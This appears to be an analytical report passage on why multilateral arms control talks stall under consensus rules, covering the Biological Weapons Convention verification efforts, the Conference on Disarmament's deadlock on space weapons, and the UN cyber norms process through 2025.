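By July most delegations sounded more willing to adopt a protocol. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states wanted Tóth's text to be the basis for adopting one that year. In *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (2001), Sood said he was confident that the group would conclude a protocol, although India had joined a statement in May demanding binding export guidelines.

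On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes" (US State Department, USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He argued mainly that the protocol would not catch violators. He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. States would declare only some of their facilities, and inspectors would visit only a few of those, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be making weapons.

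If a country has 5,000 sites capable of biological weapons work, declares 100 and receives five visits a year, its government, if it wanted to cheat, would use one of the 4,900 undeclared sites. Mahley said his government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not give accurate or complete information.

Mahley also warned that visits could expose commercial secrets, which in this industry may be as simple as the layout of a production line. The United States had described the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant, so it had the most to lose if inspectors learned where its defences were weak. He refused any concession on export controls and doubted that the United States could ratify the text. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, add that an internal American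 review had found 37 problems with the draft.

The session went on until 17 August, but the delegations could not finish even a report on their own proceedings because they disagreed over whether the report should blame the United States.

The parties met again that November for their fifth review conference. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States proposed terminating the Ad Hoc Group's mandate late in the afternoon of the final day, 7 December. John Bolton, head of the American delegation, defended the timing to reporters, saying "this is the last day, and that's when you negotiate". A European official told the Arms Control Association that the proposal had come "out of the blue". Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for a year.

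When the review conference resumed in November 2002, the parties agreed on a programme of meetings about subjects other than verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Meets, Avoids Verification Issues*. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, although nobody has formally ended its mandate.

### How far was the United States to blame?

Pearson and his co-authors called the rejection a huge mistake. They pointed out that the United States had repeatedly endorsed a binding protocol at NATO and G8 meetings, most recently in December 2000. It had also submitted only about 3.5 per cent of the group's working papers, and in them it gave no sign of objecting to the whole approach. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

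An article published by the Arms Control Association before the decision described Tóth's text as "generous to the United States on every count that Washington has considered critical". If so, the draft was weak partly because of American requests. The United States had asked for safeguards that protect companies and biodefence laboratories by limiting what inspectors can see, and it later complained that inspectors would find nothing.

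The two sides also judged the protocol by different tests. Mahley asked whether inspections would reliably uncover a violation, and by that test the protocol probably failed. Supporters thought it enough if a government planning to cheat could not be sure of going undetected. They relied on declarations, visits and investigations together, and an investigation could reach the undeclared sites that random visits would miss. The protocol had some value by this test, though how much depended on whether states would request investigations and whether Pakistan and others would succeed in weakening them.

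Ward argues that the talks would have collapsed anyway. Iran had said there would be no protocol unless its demands on transfers were met, and Russia and China still opposed investigations of outbreaks. The reactions to the American decision partly fit this view. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, found that China and India made no individual public comment in the first days, while Cuba and Iran were the harshest critics. Iran could condemn the United States without revealing whether it would have accepted the text.

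States had also attacked the chairs' texts on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, but both texts led to treaties after late concessions. Supporting Tóth's text as a "basis" for a decision did not commit states to accepting it, but it was more agreement than the group had ever had before. The United States clearly ended the negotiation. It is less certain that it also prevented a protocol, because Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan never had to decide whether to accept the text.

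The consensus rule mattered less than it may seem. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), argues that without the rule the Ad Hoc Group could have carried on, as some delegates wanted. But Whitehair and Brugger report that most countries were unwilling to continue after the American announcement. An inspection system would have been worth much less to them if the United States and its biotechnology industry were not part of it.

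### The second attempt

For the next two decades the parties barely discussed verification in detail. In December 2022 the ninth review conference put it back on the agenda by creating a working group with seven topics, one of them compliance and verification. The group had 15 days of meetings a year for four years. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also spoke at the CCW conference of November 2026, has chaired the group since 2024.

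The review conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms. One would give the parties scientific advice through an open body of experts and a smaller committee of up to 25. The other would promote cooperation and assistance under Article X, with a fund and a small steering group. Consensus in 2022 had depended on agreement on the cooperation mechanism, and some delegates insist that the two have equal prominence. At one meeting, the drafters reordered paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms would follow the same order.

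The parties agree only that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group to study verification. They disagree about what the group should cover. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Some developing countries want it to cover "all provisions" of the treaty, including Article X. Verification would then also have to examine whether rich countries were sharing technology, which would tie the two issues together again, as in the 1990s.

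The first serious setback came in December 2024. Many governments wanted to adopt the two mechanisms at a special conference in 2025, without waiting for the rest of the package, and the chair had circulated a draft decision. On the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia announced that it read the group's mandate differently, and the plan collapsed. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, put their own reading on record, but they could not adopt anything without Russia because the BWC usually makes decisions by consensus.

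The review conference had encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. When that year's last session closed on 12 December, the delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft. According to Guthrie, Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions.

The parties' annual meetings could have given the group some political direction. But Russia has blocked the rules of procedure every year since 2022 because it objects to the role of observers, so the meetings have done little more than set dates.

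### What 93.5 per cent agreement means

Officials highlight paragraphs of the draft in green once a formal meeting has agreed them, and in yellow when delegates have agreed them only in informal talks. The coloured share grew quickly during 2026:

| Date | Share of the draft | Colours counted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
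| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
| End of the August session | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

These figures are a poor guide to whether the group will adopt the report. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, agreement on a paragraph is provisional (*ad referendum*) until delegates accept the whole report, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. Yellow text is even less secure. When Meyer tried to turn it green on 17 August, a delegation objected to the first paragraph.

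The percentage also measures length, and Meyer made progress partly by setting aside the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting, and whether the new bodies should decide by consensus. In February he had warned that much of what remained involved political choices on which negotiators might fail to agree.

In September 2026, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, singled out transfer controls as deeply contested. By then, most of the text on verification was marked green, indicating less disagreement, but it only describes what a future group might discuss.

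Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The daily reports suggest that the United States should be included too. On 18 August, it was the only delegation to oppose compromise wording on the selection of experts, and the only one to speak against accepting money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union. At an earlier meeting, it had questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

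Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that he feared the parties would return to where they were in 2021.

The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining text. In a video message that day, António Guterres said that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. The session's outcome was still open. If the group adopts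 its report, the 2027 review conference will decide what to do with it, and in practice that decision will also require consensus.

### Controls outside the treaty

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from foreign companies and used the weapons against Iran. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, keep common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment that need an export licence. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides each licence application itself. The members also tell one another which applications they have refused, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot easily buy from another.

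The Australia Group also decides by consensus, but it admits only governments that already accept its purpose, so Iran and Russia have no say in its export control lists. Mexico and India, former opponents that signed the May 2001 statement demanding multilateral export rules, joined the group in 2013 and 2018. Its controls can slow a weapons programme and make it more expensive. They do less against a country that can build its own equipment, and Ward observed in 2004 that nearly all the relevant equipment was already available in almost every part of the world.

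The UN Secretary-General's mechanism covers alleged chemical and biological attacks, but not the development or production of weapons, which the Ad Hoc Group's protocol would have addressed. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of such attacks from any member state, and the Security Council endorsed the mechanism in 1988. The Secretary-General can send experts from a standing list without a Council vote, so no permanent member can veto an investigation. The experts still need the cooperation of the state whose territory they want to enter. They investigated chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, but no Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism for a suspected biological attack.

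This arrangement is now also in dispute. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called on Guterres to review it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). A review could modernise procedures that date largely from the 1980s, but it could also give governments a chance to attach conditions to investigations that no state can currently veto.

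Some delegates have begun privately discussing moving part of the working group's business to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Guthrie thinks the Protocol could accommodate scientific advice and investigations of alleged use. It has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance one mechanism against another. But many developing countries accept stronger checks only in exchange for cooperation under Article X, so they would have less reason to join talks under the Protocol.

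## Why have talks on weapons in outer space not led to a treaty?

The prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS) has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament (CD) since 1982. Unlike the BWC's parties, who spent six years negotiating a text, the CD's members have never opened negotiations on a treaty about outer space, and since 1996 they have seldom agreed on any programme of work. Meanwhile, China (2007), the United States (2008), India (2019) and Russia (2021) have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile.

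### What the 1967 treaty bans

The main legal limits on weapons in space are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article IV, states may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. They also may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres on the Moon or other celestial bodies.

The Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. A state may arm a satellite with a gun, a laser or a small missile, and the Soviet Union secretly fitted a cannon to a space station in the 1970s. Article IV also does not cover missiles that attack satellites from the ground. A nuclear-armed ballistic missile may cross space because it never enters orbit. The treaty extends the UN Charter to space, so an unprovoked attack on another country's satellite is illegal, but states may build and test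 weapons for such an attack.

No country has the right to inspect another country's satellites before launch or in orbit. This became a practical problem in February 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon and Russia denied it. That April, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space.

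PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) reports that experts want the treaty updated. But specialists who met in May 2026 to discuss how to verify the nuclear ban were wary of reopening it. Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space and helped organise the meeting, reports in its *July 2026 Newsletter* (2026) that the specialists thought it more practical to improve satellite tracking and the technology for detecting warheads on board.

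### When is a satellite a weapon?

A treaty banning weapons in space would have to define them. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris. The spacecraft has to approach an object that cannot cooperate, match its speed, grab it and pull it into another orbit. It could do the same to a working military satellite, or break off an antenna. The two operations differ only in the target and whether its owner consents.

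Negotiators could define a weapon by intent, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but observers on the ground cannot see what a spacecraft is intended for. A definition based on capability would cover repair and refuelling craft, and arguably any satellite that can steer into another one. If they defined a weapon by its use, a spacecraft would be legal until it attacked.

Missiles launched from Earth can also have more than one use. In 2008 the United States destroyed a failing satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor. A ban on every missile able to hit a satellite would therefore restrict missile defence, and several countries would refuse to accept that restriction.

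Governments read hostile intent into ambiguous manoeuvres. In March 2025 American officials said that China was practising "dogfighting" in space. Raju objects that the manoeuvres involved five spacecraft, all China's own, and gave no evidence of preparation for combat. But China had released few details about a refuelling spacecraft it launched that January, and American experts speculated about its purpose. In September 2025 an American satellite approached a British military satellite in an operation that the two governments had planned together and announced afterwards. International law does not explicitly require states to give notice of a close approach or keep a minimum distance.

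### How the Conference on Disarmament stopped working

During the Cold War, the CD and its predecessors could reach consensus because the United States and the Soviet Union usually settled the main points between themselves first. Cartagena (2019), in *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament*, gives the example of the treaty that bans altering the environment as a method of war. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the other members agreed on a treaty within a year. When the Soviet bloc dissolved, its former members and many other states began to pursue their own priorities, and each of them had a veto. The last treaty negotiated in the CD was the nuclear test ban of 1996. India blocked it there, so other governments took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it.

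The CD has to adopt a programme of work every year. Until the mid-1990s, the programme was little more than a timetable. Members set up negotiating committees through separate decisions, and they finished drafting the test ban without formally adopting a programme. From about 1995, however, they came to expect the programme to create the working groups and define what each could negotiate, so adopting it meant deciding which treaties to pursue.

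Members also began to make one set of talks conditional on another. The United States wanted a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, but rejected a parallel group on space. Russia and China refused to discuss fissile material without one. China had a strategic reason to link the two issues. If the United States built missile defences in space, China might need more warheads to get past them, and so more fissile material.

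Even when members reached a compromise, it lasted only until the end of the year. In 1998 the CD set up a group on fissile material, which worked for three weeks before the annual session ended. The following year members could not agree on a new programme, so the group never met again.

In 2003 China dropped its demand that space talks have a mandate to negotiate, and accepted discussions instead. The CD remained deadlocked until May 2009, when it adopted a programme that created groups on four subjects: fissile material, nuclear disarmament, space, and guarantees that nuclear powers would not attack states without nuclear weapons. Only the group on fissile material had an explicit mandate to negotiate a treaty.

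Pakistan joined the consensus in May but then did not agree to the arrangements for carrying out the programme, including the timetable. A ban on future production would have left India with larger existing stocks, and India had recently gained an exemption from international restrictions on nuclear trade. The 2009 session ended before any of the groups could start work.

Pakistan had no comparable objection to talks on space, and it has long supported a treaty on space weapons. But the four groups agreed in May belonged to one programme, so Pakistan's objection to one of them had also stopped the space talks by August. If members had decided on each group separately, Pakistan could have blocked only the talks on fissile material. They might never have agreed to the space group by itself, though, because the United States accepted it partly to get the fissile material negotiations.

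Later attempts were more modest. In 2018 the CD created groups to discuss its main subjects. Cartagena accepts that this was a "mini-breakthrough" but points out that a negotiating body was now holding debates instead. In 2020 the CD's presidents proposed another set of groups, each with the same amount of time, five half-day meetings. Members accepted none of three successive drafts. Iran's main written objections concerned nuclear disarmament and fissile material, but the space group could not start either.

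By 2026 the Conference on Disarmament (CD) had gone thirty years without completing a treaty. Its decline has become hard to reverse because many governments no longer send it a separate ambassador, and military and scientific experts have left Geneva. Even if members agreed to a serious negotiation, they could not begin it at once. Cartagena argues that members keep the CD going because its consensus rule protects each of them from being outvoted. He does not think the rule alone caused the paralysis, since it worked when the major powers cooperated.

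### A treaty or rules of behaviour?

Russia and China presented a draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in 2008 and revised it in 2014. States would promise not to place weapons in space and not to threaten or use force against one another's space objects. The draft defined a space weapon by purpose, as an object produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects, or to harm people. A debris-removal craft would therefore be legal unless someone converted it into a weapon. The conversion might require only new software, so other states would struggle to detect it.

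The United States called the draft "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the definition was incomplete and that the draft lacked strong provisions for verification, which Russia and China had left to a possible later agreement. It also objected that the ban on placing weapons in space would not stop states from developing, testing and stockpiling anti-satellite missiles on the ground. China had destroyed a satellite with such a missile a year before presenting the draft. Russia and China could argue that their text made firing one at another party's satellite an illegal use of force, but a party could still build up an arsenal and test it against its own satellites.

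These are good objections to the text, but they do not fully explain the American position. In 2006 the Bush administration adopted a policy of opposing any new legal limits on American access to or use of space. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, since named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Raju writes that this would be the first time a state had openly deployed weapons there. The Russian and Chinese draft would ban such interceptors but allow the ground-based missiles that both sponsors possess. American negotiators therefore had reason to reject the draft even without the verification problem.

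In November 2025 the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The American delegation objected to the resolution's mention of the draft treaty.

Western governments have mostly preferred voluntary rules of behaviour. They argue that almost any manoeuvrable satellite could be dangerous, so states should agree on what not to do with their satellites. States could promise, for example, not to approach another country's satellite without notice. This kind of rule needs less intrusive verification than a ban on weapons because radar and telescopes can often detect a close approach, although they cannot reveal its purpose.

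The main drawback of voluntary rules is that a government can break them without breaking the law. China has argued that talks should be about what is legal and illegal, not about "responsible behaviour". Golden Dome has also made the Western position harder to defend. Other states would probably see its interceptors in orbit as a threat to their satellites, but none of the American allies that promote responsible behaviour publicly criticised the plan in 2025. Canada's defence minister said Canada should join.

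Raju points out that a treaty and voluntary rules could coexist. Governments could agree now to give notice of close approaches and keep negotiating about weapons. In practice, each side has suspected the other of favoring an approach that avoids restrictions on its own forces.

### Attempts outside the Conference

With the CD blocked, governments tried several other formats:

| Talks | Main sponsors | Result | Main objectors |
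|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct, 2008–2015 | European Union | No agreed text | Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa |
| Expert group, 2018–2019 | Russia and China | No substantive report | United States |
| Open-ended working group, 2022–2023 | United Kingdom and other Western states | No report | Russia |
| Expert group, 2023–2024 | Russia and China | Report by consensus | None |
| Single working group, 2025–2028 | Brazil and Egypt | Still meeting | Russia, on procedure |

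The European Union drafted its code of conduct for space activities first and consulted most other governments later. Under the code, states would have promised to avoid damaging satellites, with some exceptions, and to notify one another of risky manoeuvres. More than 100 governments came to New York in July 2015 to negotiate it. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa insisted that such talks needed a mandate from the General Assembly. Some delegations also disliked a reference to self-defence, which they thought might legitimise attacks in space. The EU could have opened the code to whichever states were willing, but without Russia, China and India it would have left out much of the world's space activity. The meeting ended without agreement on a text, although no formal veto had blocked one.

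China and Russia then pressed for an expert group to prepare for a treaty. The South China Morning Post's *US accuses China and Russia of undermining space peace push* reports that while experts from 25 governments held closed talks in Geneva, the United States accused China and Russia of raising the risk of conflict by developing anti-satellite weapons. In March 2019 the group failed to agree on a substantive report, and China and Russia blamed the United States.

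The next group, an open-ended working group, followed the Western approach. *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (Project Ploughshares, 2025), from a Canadian peace research institute, records that delegates discussed existing law at the first session, threats at the second and possible rules of behaviour at the third, then sought consensus on recommendations at the last, from 28 August to 1 September 2023. Russia refused to accept a report, so the chair, Hellmut Lagos of Chile, could only publish a summary under his own name.

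The United States had already blocked a report from a group sponsored by Russia and China, and Russia had blocked one from a group sponsored by Western states. But the expert group of 2023 and 2024, another Russian and Chinese initiative about a possible treaty, agreed on a report, which came out in August 2024, according to a witness who testified to Canadian parliamentarians (openparliament.ca, 2024).

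The report's modest content probably helped. According to a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025), the experts recommended that governments study the report and consider various elements further. An American expert could accept this without committing Washington to a treaty, and a Russian expert could present it as progress towards one.

By then the General Assembly had approved two new working groups, a Western-backed one on rules of behaviour and a Russian-backed one on a treaty. They would have covered many of the same subjects in parallel, and small delegations would have struggled to attend both. In late 2024, Brazil and Egypt led a successful effort to merge them.

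### One working group, two tracks

The merged group is to make recommendations on preventing an arms race in space "in all its aspects". The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* lists two five-day sessions a year in Geneva from 2025 to 2028.

Delegates spent the first session, in April 2025, on procedure and could not agree on an agenda or on whether non-governmental organisations could attend. Many states wanted to start the substantive discussion, but Russia reportedly kept raising procedural objections. West (2025), in *Open in Name Only*, had seen the session as a chance to move beyond the dispute over whether measures should be legally binding or voluntary.

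In July 2025 the group compromised by dividing its work into two tracks, one on possible legal obligations and one on voluntary measures (Samson and West, 2025, *Space Security in Geneva*). Many topics, including the deliberate destruction of satellites, appear on both. This duplication takes extra time, but it lets each side discuss a problem without conceding that the solution must be a treaty or a voluntary rule.

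The compromise also limited outside participation. Non-governmental organisations needed advance approval and could make only one statement, on the last day. One state anonymously vetoed the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Few organisations thought the trip worthwhile.

Delegates also disagreed about whether they could discuss existing law. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands wanted a shared understanding of such terms to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Russia replied that interpreting the treaty amounted to revising it and lay outside the group's mandate. It also suggested that international humanitarian law did not apply in space, while most states held that it did.

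This last dispute matters because private satellites often serve both armies and civilians. Russia and Iran argued that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Few delegations denied this, but several answered that an attacker would still have to follow the usual rules protecting civilians. In 2022 a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat cut off tens of thousands of customers across Europe and disrupted German wind farms.

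In July 2025, the group discussed weapons in orbit but not Golden Dome, the largest known plan to put them there. Nobody mentioned the plan by name, and the American delegation spoke only once, to exercise a right of reply.

The third session, in July 2026, was more concrete. Canada and Pakistan presented working papers, according to *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna. The Philippine space agency, PhilSA (2026), reported that the Philippines was among the states that raised the protection of satellites on which civilians and humanitarian operations depend. Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested that governments could identify such satellites in the existing UN register of space objects. This would help least with the satellites that are hardest to protect, those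 that may carry messages for both civilian and military users, such as a hospital and an army.

The year's second session does not seem to have built on this. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (early December 2026), a brief summary of reporting by Breaking Defense, said the second year of talks had achieved very little. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares said the opposing governments seemed to be living in two different worlds. The group has four more sessions. Its mandate is to produce recommendations, so a treaty would need a further decision.

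### Debris guidelines and the pledge on anti-satellite tests

Governments have reached consensus on other questions about space. VCDNP's *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025) describes a September 2025 workshop where diplomats and policymakers from 18 countries discussed what the PAROS talks could learn from successes in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS).

In 2007 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) adopted voluntary guidelines on space debris. Fragments in orbit travel fast enough to wreck any country's satellite, so every country with satellites had an interest in reducing them. The main space agencies, including those of Russia and China, had already agreed on similar technical guidelines. COPUOS also leaves weapons to other bodies, so delegates could agree on how to dispose of old rockets without settling the dispute over a weapons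 treaty.

In 2010 the committee began work on a broader set of guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. By 2018 delegates had agreed on 21 guidelines but not on seven others. They adopted the 21 in 2019 and left the rest for later. In the CD, by contrast, members had refused to start work on any subject until they had settled the terms for all of them.

The debris guidelines advise against deliberate destruction that creates long-lasting fragments, but they are not binding and did not prevent Russia from destroying an old satellite with a missile in November 2021. The test produced more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

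In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited other countries to do the same. That December the General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Under a consensus rule the resolution would have failed, because Russia and China voted against it. India abstained, so the United States was the only one of the four countries that had destroyed satellites since 2007 to vote in favour.

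The pledge avoids part of the problem of defining a weapon because it bans a specific act, destroying a satellite in a test. Other countries can see when this happens because it leaves a cloud of debris. Governments may still own anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting anything or use them in a war. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite, so it gave up fairly little. Russia and China complained that the resolution did not restrict the weapons themselves, much as the United States had complained about their draft treaty.

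Russia and China support the guidelines, which contain little that would constrain their armed forces. The pledge is more precise about the most destructive kind of test, but the states that most need to accept it have refused.

Consensus is now under strain in COPUOS as well. In February 2026 its scientific and technical subcommittee adopted only a procedural report, which records decisions without the usual summary of the discussion. Jenet, Schuman and colleagues (2026) write in *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* that delegations broadly agreed on the main technical and policy issues but ran into difficulty when some of them contested wording that earlier reports had used for years.

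## Why did cyber talks reach agreements under the same rule?

Since 2004, eight UN groups have worked on how governments should behave in cyberspace. All of them needed consensus, like the talks on autonomous weapons, biological weapons and space, but six of the eight ended with an agreed report. Their subject is just as hard to separate from civilian life, since knowledge of a software flaw can help a company repair it or an intelligence agency break in. The consensus rule alone is therefore not enough to cause deadlock.

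### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998 with a resolution on how new information technologies could affect the security of states. The Assembly adopted it without a vote and later asked for a group of governmental experts. Henriksen (2019) writes in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* that this first group of 15 experts never agreed on a report.

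By the time a second group met in 2009, cyberattacks had disrupted Estonia and accompanied Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. In its short 2010 report, the group said that states were developing information technologies for war and intelligence, and that further dialogue was needed. In 2013 a third group agreed that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. China had long stressed how difficult it would be to apply the law there, but the experts could agree that it applied without saying how.

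The fourth group had experts from 20 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms", including these three:

- A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it bans nothing that was previously legal.
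- A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A government that never looks for hackers on its own networks can say that it did not know about them.
- A state should not harm the teams that respond to cyber emergencies in other countries, or use its own teams for attacks. Governments lose little by sparing these teams, whose work is defensive.

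Other norms cover human rights online, supply chain security, the reporting of software flaws, and help for states under attack. These norms describe acts rather than tools, so the experts did not have to define a cyberweapon.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* found that much of the text was recycled from earlier documents, although the United States got the norms it wanted on infrastructure and computer emergency response teams. The GGE report itself says its eleven norms do not seek to limit action otherwise consistent with international law, so a government that accepted them all gave up very little.

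### The collapse of 2017

Western governments hoped that a fifth group, with 25 members, would explain how international law applies. The experts disagreed about self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law. The right of self-defence allows a state to use force after an armed attack. Countermeasures are normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law, such as disabling the servers behind a hack against it. International humanitarian law would limit cyber operations during a war.

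In June 2017 the group ended without a report. *Back to Square One?*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, names Russia, China and Cuba as the opponents of these references. Henriksen is less certain about Russia and China, but quotes Cuba's objection that some states wanted to "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". Cuba feared that powerful countries would use force against states they accused of hacking, which was reasonable because attackers can hide their identity.

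The objectors' legal argument was weaker because the experts had already agreed that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace, and the Charter contains the right of self-defence. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) concluded that the objectors had deliberately politicised settled law.

The United States did not want the final draft either. Its expert, Markoff (2017), said in *Explanation of Position* that the draft dealt inadequately with all three subjects and that publishing a report without a clear position on them would be destabilising. So by the end, each side preferred no report to one on the other's terms.

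According to an analysis in The Cipher Brief, the demand for detail prevented agreement: "precision is the enemy of agreement in international negotiations". The United States could rely on its right of self-defence whatever the group wrote, so it did not need the sentence it wanted. A vaguer report might have passed, as vaguer reports had in 2013 and 2015.

### Two groups at once

In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, while the United States proposed another expert group. The General Assembly created both. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, record the votes on these and later proposals:

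| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Open-ended working group (Russia) | 119 | 46 | 14 |
| 2018 | Sixth expert group (United States) | 138 | 12 | 16 |
| 2020 | Second working group, for five years (Russia and others), committee vote | 104 | 50 | 20 |
| 2022 | Permanent Programme of Action (France and others) | 156 | 7 | 14 |
| 2022 | All proposals to stay in the working group (Russia and others) | 112 | 52 | 8 |

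The Assembly adopted both sides' proposals in 2018 and again in 2022. It has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both proposals in 2018, and at least 75 in 2022. Many governments evidently cared more about keeping the talks going than about who sponsored them.

Both groups created in 2018 agreed on consensus reports in 2021. They could build on the norms and legal findings of earlier reports, and the expert group settled one of the 2017 disputes with cautious wording, noting that international humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict. This acknowledged the law without treating ordinary hacking as war.

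Each side also had reasons not to block the other's group. If Russia had blocked the American-backed group, Western governments could have blocked the Russian-backed one in return. And if only one group had issued a report, its sponsor would have had a strong claim to lead any later talks.

### The working group of 2021 to 2025

The second working group began with a dispute over observers. In the first group, states had kept most non-governmental organisations and companies out of the formal sessions. Some delegations wanted to change this before adopting a programme of work, and the opening session ended without one. Similar disputes have stopped formal meetings under the CCW and the BWC, but here the delegations kept meeting. In spring 2022 they accepted a compromise from the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. It still let a single state veto an organisation, but encouraged states to do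 so sparingly and explain why.

The two resolutions of 2022 then raised the prospect of rival forums after 2025. France and its partners wanted a permanent Programme of Action to put the existing norms into practice. Russia wanted to settle the question inside the working group, where it had a veto. Dominioni and Persi Paoli report that other delegations kept pressing for a single forum, partly because small countries had struggled to staff two.

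Gafoor sent delegations questions before each session and left the hardest subjects until late. He also avoided the names that identified each camp. The 2024 report called the future body an "open-ended action-oriented permanent mechanism", combining "open-ended" from the Russian model with "action-oriented" from the French one.

The group's most practical result was a directory of government officials whom other states can contact during a cyber incident. Russia had proposed the directory, which opened in May 2024. The group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025.

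The group left a lot out to get consensus. Digital Watch reports that many delegations regretted the removal of a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms. The UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) contains similar complaints about international law. Australia regretted that the main paragraph on law did not mention human rights law. Egypt called the lack of a dedicated group on international law "very alarming". Switzerland acknowledged that there had been no breakthrough on the most contentious issues.

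The 2017 dispute was still unresolved. In the same compendium, Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to cyberspace, and Cuba opposed forcing the idea that humanitarian law applies there. The United States had insisted in 2017 on a clear statement that humanitarian law applied, but eight years later it settled for, and welcomed, the report's reference to discussion of that law.

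The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the report but later joined consensus on the General Assembly resolution endorsing it. When it did so, it also dissociated itself from a fifth paragraph, according to its *Explanation of vote*.

### A permanent forum

The resolution, adopted in December 2025, created the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN body for cyber security between states. It holds a plenary session every year and has two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build their defences. A review conference will follow in 2030. The Mechanism decides by consensus, and a single state can still block an organisation from taking part. During the negotiations, some delegations suggested putting such objections to a majority vote, but the final report did not include this.

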